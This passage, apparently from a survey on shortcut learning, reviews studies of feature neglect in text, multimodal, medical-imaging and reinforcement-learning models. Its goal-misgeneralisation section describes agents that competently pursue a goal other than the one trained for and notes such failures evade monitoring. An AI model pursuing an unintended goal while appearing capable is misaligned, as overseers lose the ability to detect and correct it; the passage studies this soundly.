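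They measured extractability in bits by prequential coding, as Marty and colleagues later did for description length. The target's *relative extractability* is the number of bits for the spurious feature divided by the number for the target. If the spurious feature takes 300 bits and the target takes 100, the ratio is 3, and the target is easier to extract.

The first test used a small untrained network and 200,000 sequences of ten numbers. The spurious feature was the presence of the number 2. When the target was the presence of the number 1, which is equally easy, the network stopped making errors once 0.1% of the examples (200 sequences) separated the two features. When the target was whether the first and last numbers matched, the network kept relying on the presence of the 2 even when separating examples made up a large share of the data.

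The main test used 20 sets of generated English sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical. In one set, the target was agreement between subject and verb, and the spurious feature was a singular noun just before the verb. Each set began with 2,000 sentences that had both features or neither. The researchers then replaced between 0.1% and 50% of them with separating examples and recorded the lowest share at which the fine-tuned model became almost perfect.

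| Model | Correlation between relative extractability and the share needed |
|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 |
| T5 | −0.67 |
| LSTM with pretrained word vectors | −0.58 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 |

The negative correlations mean that models needed fewer separating examples when the target was relatively easy to extract. For pairs with a high ratio, they needed none. Without separating examples, either feature was enough to predict the label, as in the experiments with colour and shape, and the models used the grammatical one. Pretraining seems to have made this possible. BERT and T5 could learn the target in all 20 sets, whereas the LSTM, a recurrent network with only its word vectors pretrained, could learn it in 11.

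The correlations work better as a forecast than as an explanation. To measure how extractable the target was, the researchers trained the same model to tell sentences with both features from separating examples, the same distinction it must learn in the main test. For RoBERTa, the extractability of the spurious feature alone predicted the share of separating examples needed almost as well as the ratio did (−0.73). Lovering and colleagues note that they have not shown extractability to be the cause. They suggest changing it directly, for instance by training a model on sentence structure before fine-tuning.

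*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) applied the same measure to GPT-2 models trained with rewards instead of labels and found that this training favors features that are easier to extract.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect pretraining to help. Suppose most film reviews that mention a certain actor are positive. A network trained from scratch may learn to use the actor's name. A model pretrained to fill in hidden words can also use the rest of the review to estimate which words would fit in the name's position. *On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling* (2021) proves that learning the label from such estimates is at least as easy as learning it from the word itself. But the paper notes that no proof of this kind can guarantee that a network will use the estimates.

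### Shortcuts in question answering

In *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) compared shortcuts in real reading-comprehension questions. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa only on questions that every shortcut under study could solve, then tested them on questions that only one of the shortcuts could solve.

Three of the shortcuts apply when the model has to copy the answer from a passage. It can take the answer from the first sentence, take it from the sentence that shares the longest run of words with the question, or pick the only name or date of the right type. Both models relied most on the first sentence. They also scored better when one of the other shortcuts worked than when none did, so they had learned a mixture of shortcuts.

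Early in training on multiple-choice questions, the models favoured options that shared words with the passage. They later came to favour options containing a word common in correct answers, such as "and" in one dataset. Shinoda and colleagues suggest that pretrained models can already detect shared words, but need hundreds of steps to learn which word is common in a particular dataset's correct answers.

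The researchers then measured how many bits it took to transmit the answers when only one shortcut worked. The table gives the totals in thousands of bits. SQuAD and NaturalQuestions require copying the answer from the passage, and RACE and ReClor are multiple-choice.

| Dataset | Shortcut | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | First sentence | 4.65 | 4.22 |
| | Shared words | 4.94 | 3.73 |
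| | Answer type | 5.75 | 4.52 |
| NaturalQuestions | First sentence | 6.28 | 5.37 |
| | Shared words | 12.24 | 9.08 |
| | Answer type | 11.76 | 8.83 |
| RACE | Favoured word | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| | Shared words | 4.16 | 3.55 |
| ReClor | Favoured word | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| | Shared words | 0.55 | 0.52 |

The preferred shortcut has the shortest description in every case except RoBERTa on SQuAD. Each row for a dataset uses different questions, so some of the difference in description length may come from how hard those questions are to answer by any method.

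Shinoda and colleagues appear to contradict Lovering and colleagues, concluding that easier shortcuts need *fewer* counterexamples. They varied the share of training questions on which a shortcut fails, and looked for the share at which BERT scored equally well whether or not the shortcut worked. That share was 70% for the first-sentence shortcut, 80% for the favoured-word shortcut and 90% for the shortcut based on words shared with the passage. For the other two shortcuts, the scores were unequal at almost every share.

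Lovering and colleagues looked for almost perfect accuracy, which requires the model to stop using the spurious feature. The other study looked for equal scores, which don't require that. A model can also have unequal scores without using the shortcut, because questions that repeat the wording of the passage may be easier for people and models alike. Suppose a model that ignores the shortcut scores 80% on these questions and 70% on the rest. Adding counterexamples until the scores match would push it past the point where it had stopped using the shortcut. The high percentages may therefore reflect differences in difficulty more than the strength of the shortcut.

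### Prompts whose examples fit two rules

A large language model can also learn a task from examples in its prompt, which is called *in-context learning*. Its weights stay fixed, so gradient starvation can't occur while it processes the examples. Any preference between two features must come from earlier training or from the prompt itself.

In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) tested which of two rules a language model follows when the examples in its prompt fit both. Each prompt contained 16 labelled texts. In one set, every text labelled 1 was a positive film review and every text labelled 0 was a negative restaurant review, so the label could stand for sentiment or subject. They then gave the model texts where the rules disagreed, such as positive restaurant reviews.

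The experiments used two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 in January 2023: the base model, davinci, and text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had also trained to follow instructions. Each task set its usual feature against several alternatives, including length, capital letters and particular words. The table gives the average share of texts with conflicting features that each model labelled by the usual feature.

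| Usual feature | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a review | 89.3% | 97.3% |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 31.9% | 66.1% |
| Answer to a yes-or-no question | 38.2% | 73.4% |
| Whether a comment is toxic | 45.8% | 45.9% |

On reviews, both models relied on sentiment rather than features that are much simpler for an untrained network, such as whether the text ends in an exclamation mark. On the two tasks that require comparing texts, the base model tended to use the superficial feature, while the instruction-trained model tended to use the usual one. The toxicity figures are harder to interpret because, with two possible labels, the shares for the two rules always add up to 100%, so a model that used neither rule and guessed would also score about 50%.

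Choosing sentiment could be a sensible guess about what the user wants, since people ask for sentiment labels far more often than punctuation labels. Si and colleagues' attempts to change the models' choice help test this. They added an instruction naming the intended feature, replaced the labels 0 and 1 with descriptive words, or changed half of the examples to contradict sentiment. The table shows how often text-davinci-002 then followed the other feature of a review.

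| Intended feature | Original prompt | Instruction | Descriptive labels | Contradicting examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film or restaurant | 7.6% | 98.9% | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| Capitalised words | 1.6% | 38.3% | 12.8% | 43.8% |
| Length | 1.4% | 18.9% | 72.3% | 23.9% |
| Final punctuation | 0.9% | about 15% | 3.4% | 2.0% |

The model could clearly use the subject of a review but had taken sentiment to be the task. Such a misunderstanding can't explain the punctuation result, because the model kept labelling by sentiment after an explicit instruction and after eight examples that ruled sentiment out. Adding a written explanation to each example raised the punctuation figure to 49.5%, no better than guessing. Instructions hardly helped the base model with any task. On average across the alternative features, they lowered the base model's use of the intended feature by 2.4 percentage points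 but raised text-davinci-002's by 24.2.

These results come from models several generations old, and current ones may not have the same preferences. A more recent experiment, reported in both *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (2026) and *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026), tested models with 30 billion and 235 billion parameters. The prompts paired countries with sports or companies with people, and the model had to complete a new pair. Some sets of examples identified the intended relation, and others left it ambiguous. For instance, a company paired with someone who both founded and runs it would fit two rules.

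Both models were more accurate with the identifying examples than with the ambiguous ones, and the gap generally widened as the number of examples rose from two to eight. Ambiguous examples therefore still cause errors in much larger and newer models. But the experiment recorded only whether each answer was the intended one, not which rule the models preferred, so its results neither confirm nor contradict the preferences that Si and colleagues found.

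### Conflicts between text, images and sound

Evidence from recent models is more direct when the competing features come from different modalities. Piao, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a cue-conflict test, *Tri-PvP*, for models that accept text, images and sound together. In each of its 8,000 examples, the three inputs indicate three different answers. For example, a photograph might show a cat while the recording has a barking dog and the text states that a bird is present. The questions avoid words such as "see" and "hear" and don't list possible answers.

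Earlier tests usually compared photographs with written or spoken statements, so a preference for images could have been a preference for direct evidence over claims. To separate these explanations, Piao and colleagues presented each set of conflicting answers in four versions. The image was either a photograph or a picture of a written sentence, and the sound was either a recording or a spoken sentence. The text was always a statement.

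The five models tested were Qwen2.5-Omni, Qwen3-Omni, MiniCPM-o 4.5, Gemma 4 E4B and Gemini 3 Flash. Another language model sorted the answers by which inputs they matched, and its labels matched those of human checkers on 97.1% of a sample. The image was the most common choice in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and test version, often accounting for more than 60% of answers. Both exceptions were Qwen2.5-Omni with written images. Sound was the least common choice in 18 combinations, usually accounting for less than 10% of answers, and both exceptions were Gemma 4 with spoken sentences.

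The form of the image or sound also affected which one the models followed. When the sounds were spoken sentences, Qwen2.5-Omni followed photographs in 49.7% of cases but images of text in only 12.7%. In sound, however, words had more influence. When the images were photographs, Gemma 4 followed spoken sentences in 25.4% of cases but recordings in only 0.9%. Piao and colleagues suggest that this difference comes from the encoders' pretraining, because image encoders usually learn to recognise the contents of pictures, while many audio encoders first learn to transcribe speech. They did not test this by changing the encoders.

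In these tests the image always came first, then the sound, then the text. The researchers also tried all six orders with Qwen2.5-Omni and Gemma 4. The table shows how often Gemma 4 followed each input when all three were statements.

| Input | Placed first | Placed second | Placed third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 75.9% | 17.4% | 46.1% |
| Sound | 24.3% | 7.1% | 4.7% |
| Text | 45.4% | 6.3% | 22.3% |

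Averaged over the input orders, Qwen2.5-Omni still followed the image most often, in 46.5% of cases. But much of the image's apparent advantage in the main test came from its position. The model was more likely to follow whichever input came last, so the standard order probably understated its preference for images. The other three models were tested only with the image first, so the size of their preference is uncertain.

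Other tests have had different results. Piao and colleagues cite two 2025 studies in which models favored text, over images in one by Huyu Wu and colleagues and over sound in one by Cheng Wang and colleagues. The modality a model follows therefore seems to depend on the test as well as the model.

### What the layers contain

Piao and colleagues also trained probes to predict whether Qwen2.5-Omni and Gemma 4 would follow each modality, using each layer's activations just before the answer. Most probes did better than chance within the first two layers. With photographs, the image probe for Qwen2.5-Omni reached about 80% accuracy, where chance is 50%. Accuracy levelled off early in Qwen2.5-Omni and peaked in the middle to late layers of Gemma 4. With recordings, Gemma 4's sound probe stayed close to chance.

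These probes predict the model's choice, whereas the probes in earlier sections identified a feature. The poor result for sound therefore doesn't mean the barking had disappeared from Gemma 4's activations. The model so rarely followed recordings that the probe had few positive cases to learn from. Success in an early layer also doesn't prove that the model has made its choice by that layer. If a model follows images more often for animals than for music, a probe could beat chance just by detecting the topic.

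The researchers then tried to shift Gemma 4's choice without retraining it. At each word, they increased the scores the model gave with only the sound and the question, and subtracted part of the scores it gave with all the inputs. When all three inputs were statements, the share of answers that followed the image fell from 74.9% to 38.8%. The share that followed the sound rose only a little, while the share that pointed out the conflict or listed all three inputs without choosing rose from 7.2% to 38.6%.

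### Neglect or a reasonable choice?

Piao and colleagues count pointing out the conflict as the correct response, because no modality in their dataset is more reliable than another. But a model cannot infer this from a single example, and outside the test, a photograph is usually better evidence of a cat than a sentence is.

Suppose there are ten possible animals, and a picture indicates the right one 95% of the time, a caption 90% and a recording 80%, with independent errors spread evenly over the other animals. If all three disagree, the picture is right with probability 58%, the caption 27% and the recording 12%. A system that used all the evidence perfectly and had to give one answer would always follow the picture in such cases. It would therefore get the same score on a conflict test as a system that ignored sound and text.

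A test in which two inputs agree against the third would distinguish an ideal system from one that ignores sound. If the recording and the caption indicate the same animal, that animal has a 94% probability of being correct, so the ideal system chooses it over the animal in the picture. A system that ignores sound still chooses the animal in the picture, because the picture is more reliable than the caption. Researchers could also blur the picture or state that the camera is faulty, then check whether the model relies on the other inputs instead. *Tri-PvP* has no such cases, and Piao and colleagues leave cues about reliability to future work.

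Some of the results are consistent with models weighing evidence reasonably. All five models were most likely to point out the conflict when every input was a statement and none offered direct evidence, although the rate ranged from 1.5% for Qwen3-Omni to 60.1% for Qwen2.5-Omni. The effect of order is harder to justify this way, since moving a picture from first to second place doesn't make it less reliable.

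Removing a modality can show how much a model relies on it without creating contradictory evidence. In *Physics-based phenomenological characterization of cross-modal bias in multimodal models*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-Omni and Gemma 3n on 7,442 clips of actors expressing six emotions, with the face and voice together or with only one of them. The face and voice in each clip came from the same performance. For both models, the errors with face and voice together closely resembled the errors with the face alone, which suggests that the voice had little influence.

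When Gemma 3n received only the voice, most of its errors were labelling the emotion as neutral. This suggests that the model has difficulty recognising emotion from a voice, beyond any tendency to rely on faces when both are present. Ignoring the voice may therefore be reasonable for the trained model, even if better training would have made the voice useful.

Neither kind of test shows how the weakness arose. Competition between modalities during training could cause it, as it does in networks trained from scratch. An audio encoder trained mainly to transcribe words, or a shortage of clips in which tone of voice matters, could also cause it. To identify competition as the cause, researchers would need to train the same model with and without the images and compare what it learns from the sound.

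## What happens when the neglected feature matters after a distribution shift

When every red object is a square and every green object is a circle, a network can ignore either colour or shape without losing accuracy. Once that pairing breaks, which feature it ignores can greatly affect its accuracy. If colour indicates the correct label in a fraction *q* of the new images, a network that uses only colour has accuracy *q*.

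| After the shift | Colour-only network | Shape-only network |
|---|---|---|
| Colour matches the label in 50% of images | 50% | 100% |
| Colour matches the label in 10% of images | 10% | 100% |
| Shape matches the label in 50% of images | 100% | 50% |
| Shape matches the label in 10% of images | 100% | 10% |

In the first two rows, the feature that the colour-only network neglected would have given 100% accuracy. An accuracy of 10% is much worse than guessing. Reversing every answer would raise it to 90%, but nobody would know to do that without labelled examples from the new setting.

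In the last two rows, shape becomes unreliable, and the colour-only network loses no accuracy because it ignores shape. A network that gives colour two points and shape one has the same accuracy as the colour-only network in all four rows, because shape never changes its output.

### What the training data cannot settle

The training images don't show which row will apply, because red circles could later have either label. A network that labels a fraction *p* of the conflicting images by colour gets *p* of them right if colour still indicates the correct label and 1 − *p* if shape does, so its average accuracy on these images over the two cases is 50% for any *p*.

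The choice of rule must therefore depend on something other than the data, such as the architecture, the training method or a person's knowledge of the task. Geirhos and colleagues write that the intended rule is "clearly in the eye of the beholder", although people usually have firm expectations about it. Most people would say that shape defines a square, but a network trained on red squares and green circles isn't given that information.

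A system that used both features could at least detect the conflict. The network that counts colour double is less confident about a red circle than about a red square, while a colour-only network gives both the same score. Shah and colleagues found that real networks' outputs can be just as unaffected by changes in a neglected feature.

Suppose a system has one classifier for colour and another for shape, and sends an image to a person when the two disagree. If, after the shift, colour matches the label in 10% of images and shape always does, the classifiers disagree on 90% of images and are right about the rest. The rise in disagreement from zero to 90% is a clear warning, but it doesn't show which feature has failed. There would be no warning if both features reversed together.

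### When neglect helps

Using more features does not always make a network safer. Suppose that one of two features will become uninformative, and each is equally likely to be the one that does. A network that uses only colour or only shape will then have an average accuracy of 75%. Combining the two features cannot improve accuracy on single images, because they conflict in half of the images and each is equally likely to be right. If there were three features and only one failed, a majority vote would still be right every time.

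Neglect can also act as regularisation, meaning anything that discourages a network from fitting accidental patterns in its training data. A feature that randomly takes one of two values matches the labels of ten training examples about once in 1,000 times. Among 1,000 such features, at least one will probably match all ten labels. There are many more complex features than simple ones, so a complex feature that fits a small dataset is more likely than a simple one to do so by chance. A network that relies on the simple feature ignores these accidental matches.

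Ignoring a feature also protects a network from changes in it. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, added a line to one colour channel of every CIFAR-10 image, whatever its category, so the line carried no information about the label. When they made the line brighter at test time, as a faulty camera might, a ResNet's accuracy fell by at least 27%. The change would not have affected a network that ignored the line.

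This argument for ignoring a feature is weakest when a misleading feature is simple and matches the label for a lasting reason, such as how people collected the data.

### Why a reliable feature is not always enough

A network may rely on an unreliable feature even when the training data contain exceptions to it and a reliable feature would be enough. Nagarajan and colleagues looked for an explanation other than the usual ones, such as the reliable feature being noisy or hard to learn. They studied tasks in which a simple linear rule based on the reliable feature is always right. The unreliable feature is a separate input with only two values, such as a grassy or sandy background, and it is independent of the reliable feature once the label is known.

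A maximum-margin classifier does not fail on the simplest such task. Suppose the stable feature equals the label *y*, and the unreliable one equals *y* for most examples and −*y* for the rest. If the weights on these features are *w* and *s*, the score times *y* is *w* + *s* for the majority and *w* − *s* for the minority. The smallest weights that make both at least 1 are *w* = 1 and *s* = 0, so the classifier ignores the unreliable feature even if only one example in a million belongs to the minority.

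In real data, however, some examples are harder than others. Suppose 990 of 1,000 training examples have the usual background, and one example in 100 is hard, with a stable feature of only 0.2*y*. The majority will contain about ten hard examples, while the minority of ten has a 90% chance of containing none. To give every example a score of at least 1 using the stable feature alone, the classifier now needs a weight of 5, whose square is 25. Weights of 1.67 on the stable feature and 0.67 on the background meet the same requirement, and their squares add up to only 3.2. The maximum-margin classifier therefore also uses the background. If a hard example later appears with the wrong background, the classifier gives it a score of −0.33 and misclassifies it.

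Nagarajan and colleagues call this a *geometric skew*. On digits and on CIFAR-10 photographs, they found that a linear classifier needs larger weights as the number of training examples grows. They suspect that larger datasets contain more hard examples, but they take the growth as given and do not explain it. Let *r* be the size of the weights needed to classify the minority by the stable feature, divided by the size needed to classify everyone that way. If the unreliable feature is +1 or −1, its weight *s* satisfies

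1 − 2√*r* ≤ *s* ≤ 1/*r* − 1

With *r* = 0.01, *s* is at least 0.8. Reversing the background then lowers a score by at least 1.6, enough to misclassify an example that had a score of 1. With *r* = 0.9, *s* is at most 0.11. The lower bound is uninformative when *r* is above 0.25. As the exceptions disappear, *r* falls to 0 and the lower bound rises to 1, so having two sufficient features is the extreme case of the same problem.

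Gradient descent adds a second problem, which the researchers call a *statistical skew*. It affects even the simple task in which the maximum-margin classifier ignores the background. At the start, every example has the same influence on the weights, so if the background matches the label in a fraction *p* of examples, its weight grows at a rate proportional to 2*p* − 1. The errors that could correct this weight soon become tiny.

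With the exponential loss e^(−*y f*(*x*)), both weights starting at zero and *p* = 0.9, the equations for this task have an exact solution.

| Training time | Stable weight | Background weight | Background weight ÷ stable weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 4.12 | 1.08 | 0.26 |
| 10,000 | 8.70 | 1.10 | 0.13 |
| 100,000,000 | 17.91 | 1.10 | 0.06 |

The background weight never shrinks, but the stable weight grows faster, so the ratio of background to stable weight falls. Halving that ratio requires roughly squaring the training time. Reversing the background would not change any answers here unless the background also became stronger. If training stopped at time 100, it would need to be about 4 times as strong. Nagarajan and colleagues proved that the ratio falls in proportion to 1/ln *t* in all tasks of this type without a geometric skew. It falls more slowly when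 the background is a better predictor.

The researchers made two copies of each image to isolate this effect in neural networks, one with a helpful added feature and one with a misleading one. They repeated the helpful copies until they outnumbered the misleading ones 10 to 1. Repeating an image cannot change the maximum-margin boundary, so any extra reliance on the added feature had to come from the training process. A fully connected network on digits and a ResNet on CIFAR-10 were both more vulnerable to changes in the added feature when trained on the unbalanced set. The CIFAR-10 set contained only 5,000 different photographs, which kept overall accuracy low.

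Linear models do not fail on these tasks when both skews are absent. Nagarajan and colleagues expect other kinds of failure in deeper networks and on harder tasks. In one of their experiments, most training photographs of cats and dogs had a blue tint and a few had a green one, with no link between tint and species. A ResNet's accuracy still fell by at least 20% when every test image was green.

### Chest X-rays from another hospital

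The best-documented case outside the laboratory is the detection of pneumonia in chest X-rays. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained CNNs on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, then tested them on new patients from the same two institutions and on 3,807 images from a hospital network in Indiana. Radiology reports indicated pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but 1.2% of the NIH images.

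The researchers measured performance by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). This is the probability that a model scores a random image with pneumonia higher than a random image without it, so 0.5 is chance.

| Test images | AUC of the CNN trained on both sources |
|---|---|
| NIH and Mount Sinai together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

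The first figure is higher than both of the next two, which suggests that the model benefited from distinguishing between the institutions. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without using the image, would have scored 0.861 on the combined test set.

A separate CNN identified the hospital for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. But removing the tokens would not have hidden the hospital, because on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify it with at least 95% certainty.

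Zech and colleagues tested whether differences in prevalence caused the problem by assembling five training sets, each with 20,000 patients, half from each institution. They kept the overall prevalence at 5% but varied how the cases were divided between the institutions.

| Prevalence at Mount Sinai | Prevalence at NIH | AUC on the two training sources | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
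| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the hospital became more informative, the model did better on ordinary test data and generally worse in Indiana. This is good evidence that the CNNs relied more on the hospital and less on signs of the disease. The exact size of the drop in performance is uncertain because Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia.

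The neglect was only partial, since the original model still ranked patients better than chance within each institution, and its AUC in Indiana was higher than those of CNNs trained on NIH (0.725) or Mount Sinai (0.756) alone. Geirhos and colleagues describe the model as predicting pneumonia without learning much about it, which seems too strong. But some of its success within Mount Sinai could also have come from shortcuts. Another CNN could tell that hospital's emergency patients from its inpatients perfectly, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, which the researchers discovered only by looking through the images by hand.

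Early models for detecting COVID-19 in radiographs came closer to having two sufficient features. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, followed the common practice of taking every positive training image from one collection and every negative one from another. Any consistent difference between the collections therefore predicted the label perfectly. Their models lost half of their predictive performance on images from other hospitals. Pasting in the style of left-or-right marker common in positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19 more than swapping random patches did.

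Testing at other hospitals does not catch every shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that differences in how patients were positioned carried over between their datasets, so a model that relied on them could still do well in the new setting. Collecting positive and negative images from the same Spanish region did not solve the problem either. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* later looked for differences in sharpness and contrast in four COVID-19 collections. It found both in one collection assembled by computer scientists and neither in three curated by medical professionals. This is encouraging, but those three may still contain other shortcuts.

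### Agents that run past the coin

In *reinforcement learning*, a network called an agent chooses actions in an environment, and training adjusts its weights to increase the reward it receives. Neglecting a feature can affect where the agent goes as well as how it labels what it sees. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game that rewards only reaching a coin, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "go to the coin" and "go right" worked equally well. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end, still avoiding enemies and obstacles on the way.

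They call this *goal misgeneralisation*. It occurs when an agent earns little reward in a new environment because it acts capably but appears to pursue a different reward from the one used in training. Their formal definition compares two explanations of the agent's path *τ*. One averages over the goals that it might be pursuing and the other over fixed policies with no goal. Goal misgeneralisation requires low reward and, on average,

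*p*(*τ* | goal-directed agent) > *p*(*τ* | policy without a goal)

In a small grid, this test put the probability of goal-directed behaviour at 99.99% for an agent that walked to the goal's old position and 7% for an agent that got stuck when its own starting position changed. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels made the agent pursue it much more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that placing coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. Langosco and colleagues found more persistent neglect in a maze where the agent had to reach cheese near the top right corner. The agent kept using the location until the cheese could appear in quite a large area.

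### Yellow gem or red line

Langosco and colleagues also compared colour and shape, which are more similar kinds of feature than position and appearance. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line at a random place in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, which excluded mazes where it had to cross the line to reach the gem. The agent seemed to have learned colour and neglected shape.

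Part of this preference may have come from the low resolution of the agent's view. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, noticed that shrinking the images to the agent's 64 by 64 pixels made lines disappear about half the time, but gems only about 20% of the time. They redrew both objects in pure colours, simplified the maze and cut the training time from 40 hours to 40 minutes, which allowed them to train more than 1,000 agents.

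In each experiment, 100 agents trained in the same way except for the random seed, a number that determined their starting weights and training mazes. Every agent then ran the same 1,000 test mazes. An agent heading for one object stepped on the other by accident about 20% of the time, so choosing an object in 80% of mazes counted as a full preference.

Most agents preferred the yellow gem to a red line, as in the original experiment, although several had no preference. When the line was green instead of red, many agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. These agents differed only in their random seed and were equally good at finding yellow lines.

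The explanation seems to be how computers store colour. Each pixel has separate red, green and blue values, and yellow is red plus green, so an agent can detect a yellow line through either the red or the green channel. A green line looks exactly like the yellow training line in the green channel, but on a black background it is invisible in the red channel, where only the gem shows up. An agent's apparent preference for shape can therefore depend on which colour channel it happened to use.

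The researchers checked this with black backgrounds and found that roughly half the agents preferred a red line and half preferred a green one. Agents that chose green over red also tended to choose the yellow gem over the red line, as the explanation predicts. This relationship accounted for 56% of the variation between agents (*R*² = 0.56), so there may be other causes. However, one agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned something about shape.

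Rarer behaviour appeared only in larger samples. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one combined high skill with a strong preference for a white gem over a yellow line. Testing a single agent can therefore give a misleading picture of what its training method usually produces. Ramanauskas and Şimşek caution that their maze may be too simple for agents to learn a general idea of shape, and more complex agents might have a real preference between shape and colour.

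### Goals learned in stages

Developers often train an agent on one task and then another, so the first task may affect which features the agent uses in the second. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Twelve agents had one such goal, and 96 then had a second stage of training with the same goal or a different one. In these experiments the training mazes contained only one object, so the agents could find it by its colour, its shape or anything else that set it apart from the maze.

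The researchers then gave each agent a choice between two objects, using all 276 pairs from a set of 24 and running 100 trials per pair. They summarised the choices with Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. If an agent's scores for two objects are *V*ₐ and *V*ᵦ, the predicted probability that it chooses the first is

1 / (1 + 10^(−(*V*ₐ − *V*ᵦ)/400))

An object that leads another by 200 points has a 76% probability of being chosen over it. Scores fitted to three-quarters of an agent's pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences among objects, although training had not required this.

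The researchers ranked features by averaging the scores of all objects that shared each one. Shape usually had more influence than colour, the opposite of what the yellow gem result suggested. The cross shape had the most influence and black the least, probably because the maze walls were also black. The ranking also depended on which colour and shape were paired in training. An agent trained on a red cross favoured crosses over red objects, whereas one trained on a red diamond strongly favoured red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds. These results give little support to a general rule that agents prefer colour to shape or the reverse.

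Features of the first goal kept much of their influence after the agent trained on a second goal. When the two goals shared a feature, that feature gained influence and the agent learned less about the new feature. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross was much less attracted to crosses than an agent trained only on a red cross. This effect closely resembles blocking in animals.

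Brown and Young built a model of this process, partly inspired by Rescorla and Wagner. In a simplified version, an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape. Training raises both equally until the goal's value is 1.

| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
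| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

In the second row, red already contributes 0.5 when the cross first appears, so only the remaining 0.5 is split between the two features. Reversing the stages changes the final values. The order would not matter if the goals had no feature in common, and the real agents showed no strong effect of order in that case either.

The full model also allows features to differ in strength and to affect one another. It has 57 adjustable parameters for 298 agents, including some trained with a second object in the maze, and it correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.71% of clear cases. A version that ignored the order of the training stages did almost as well (87.10%), but one that considered only the last stage did much worse (77.28%). Earlier training therefore strongly affected an agent's preference, though the order of the stages usually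 made little difference.

The study used one random seed for each agent. Averages over many agents should be fairly reliable, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results suggest that any single comparison, such as the one between the red cross and the red diamond, could change if the researchers retrained the agents.

### Why a wrong goal is hard to notice

Anyone who knows the correct label can spot a misclassification. An agent pursuing the wrong goal can be harder to detect, because it takes many actions and each can look sensible. The CoinRun agent, for example, jumps over obstacles, avoids enemies and finishes the level. An agent that has lost its skills is much easier to spot because it dies or gets stuck.

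Success rates can also hide the problem. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained with the coin always on the right still collected it in 59.13% of levels where the coin could be elsewhere, but a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%. The path to the end of a level often passes through the coin, and the small difference may only reflect more skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Finding out what the agent was pursuing requires knowing how often it would touch the coin by accident.

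An agent's failure differs from a classifier's in degree. A confident wrong label also looks normal to someone who doesn't know the right one, and measuring the intended reward in the new environment would expose the agent's failure. But an agent's mistakes can build on one another, because each action affects what happens next. Langosco and colleagues argue that this makes a capable agent with the wrong goal more dangerous than an incompetent one, since it can use its skills to reach harmful situations that the other would reach only by accident. Their experiments in simple games show how such a goal can arise, but not how much harm it would do elsewhere.

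The agent's own estimate of its progress may not give a warning either. Many agents have an *actor* that chooses actions and a *critic* that predicts future reward. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's predictions on 950 CoinRun images with and without a coin. The predictions were much higher near the end of the level, but the coin made no detectable difference, so watching for a fall in predicted reward would not have revealed that the coin was missing. The actor had learned something different from the critic. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the critic's prediction was highest just before the wall, but the actor kept moving right and went through it in all 114 trials.

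## Training methods that bring the neglected feature into use

When either of two features is enough for the task, ordinary training does little to make a network learn both. Researchers have tried to bring the neglected feature into use by changing the loss, training several models that must differ from one another, retraining part of a trained network, and adding examples in which the features conflict. The methods differ in how much information they need beyond the original training set. Some need none during training, although choosing between the resulting models can still require it.

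### Penalising large scores

In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki and colleagues propose *spectral decoupling*, which replaces weight decay with a penalty on the network's scores:

loss = Σᵢ log(1 + e^(−*yᵢŷᵢ*)) + (*λ*/2) Σᵢ *ŷᵢ*²

Here *ŷᵢ* is the score for example *i*, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty.

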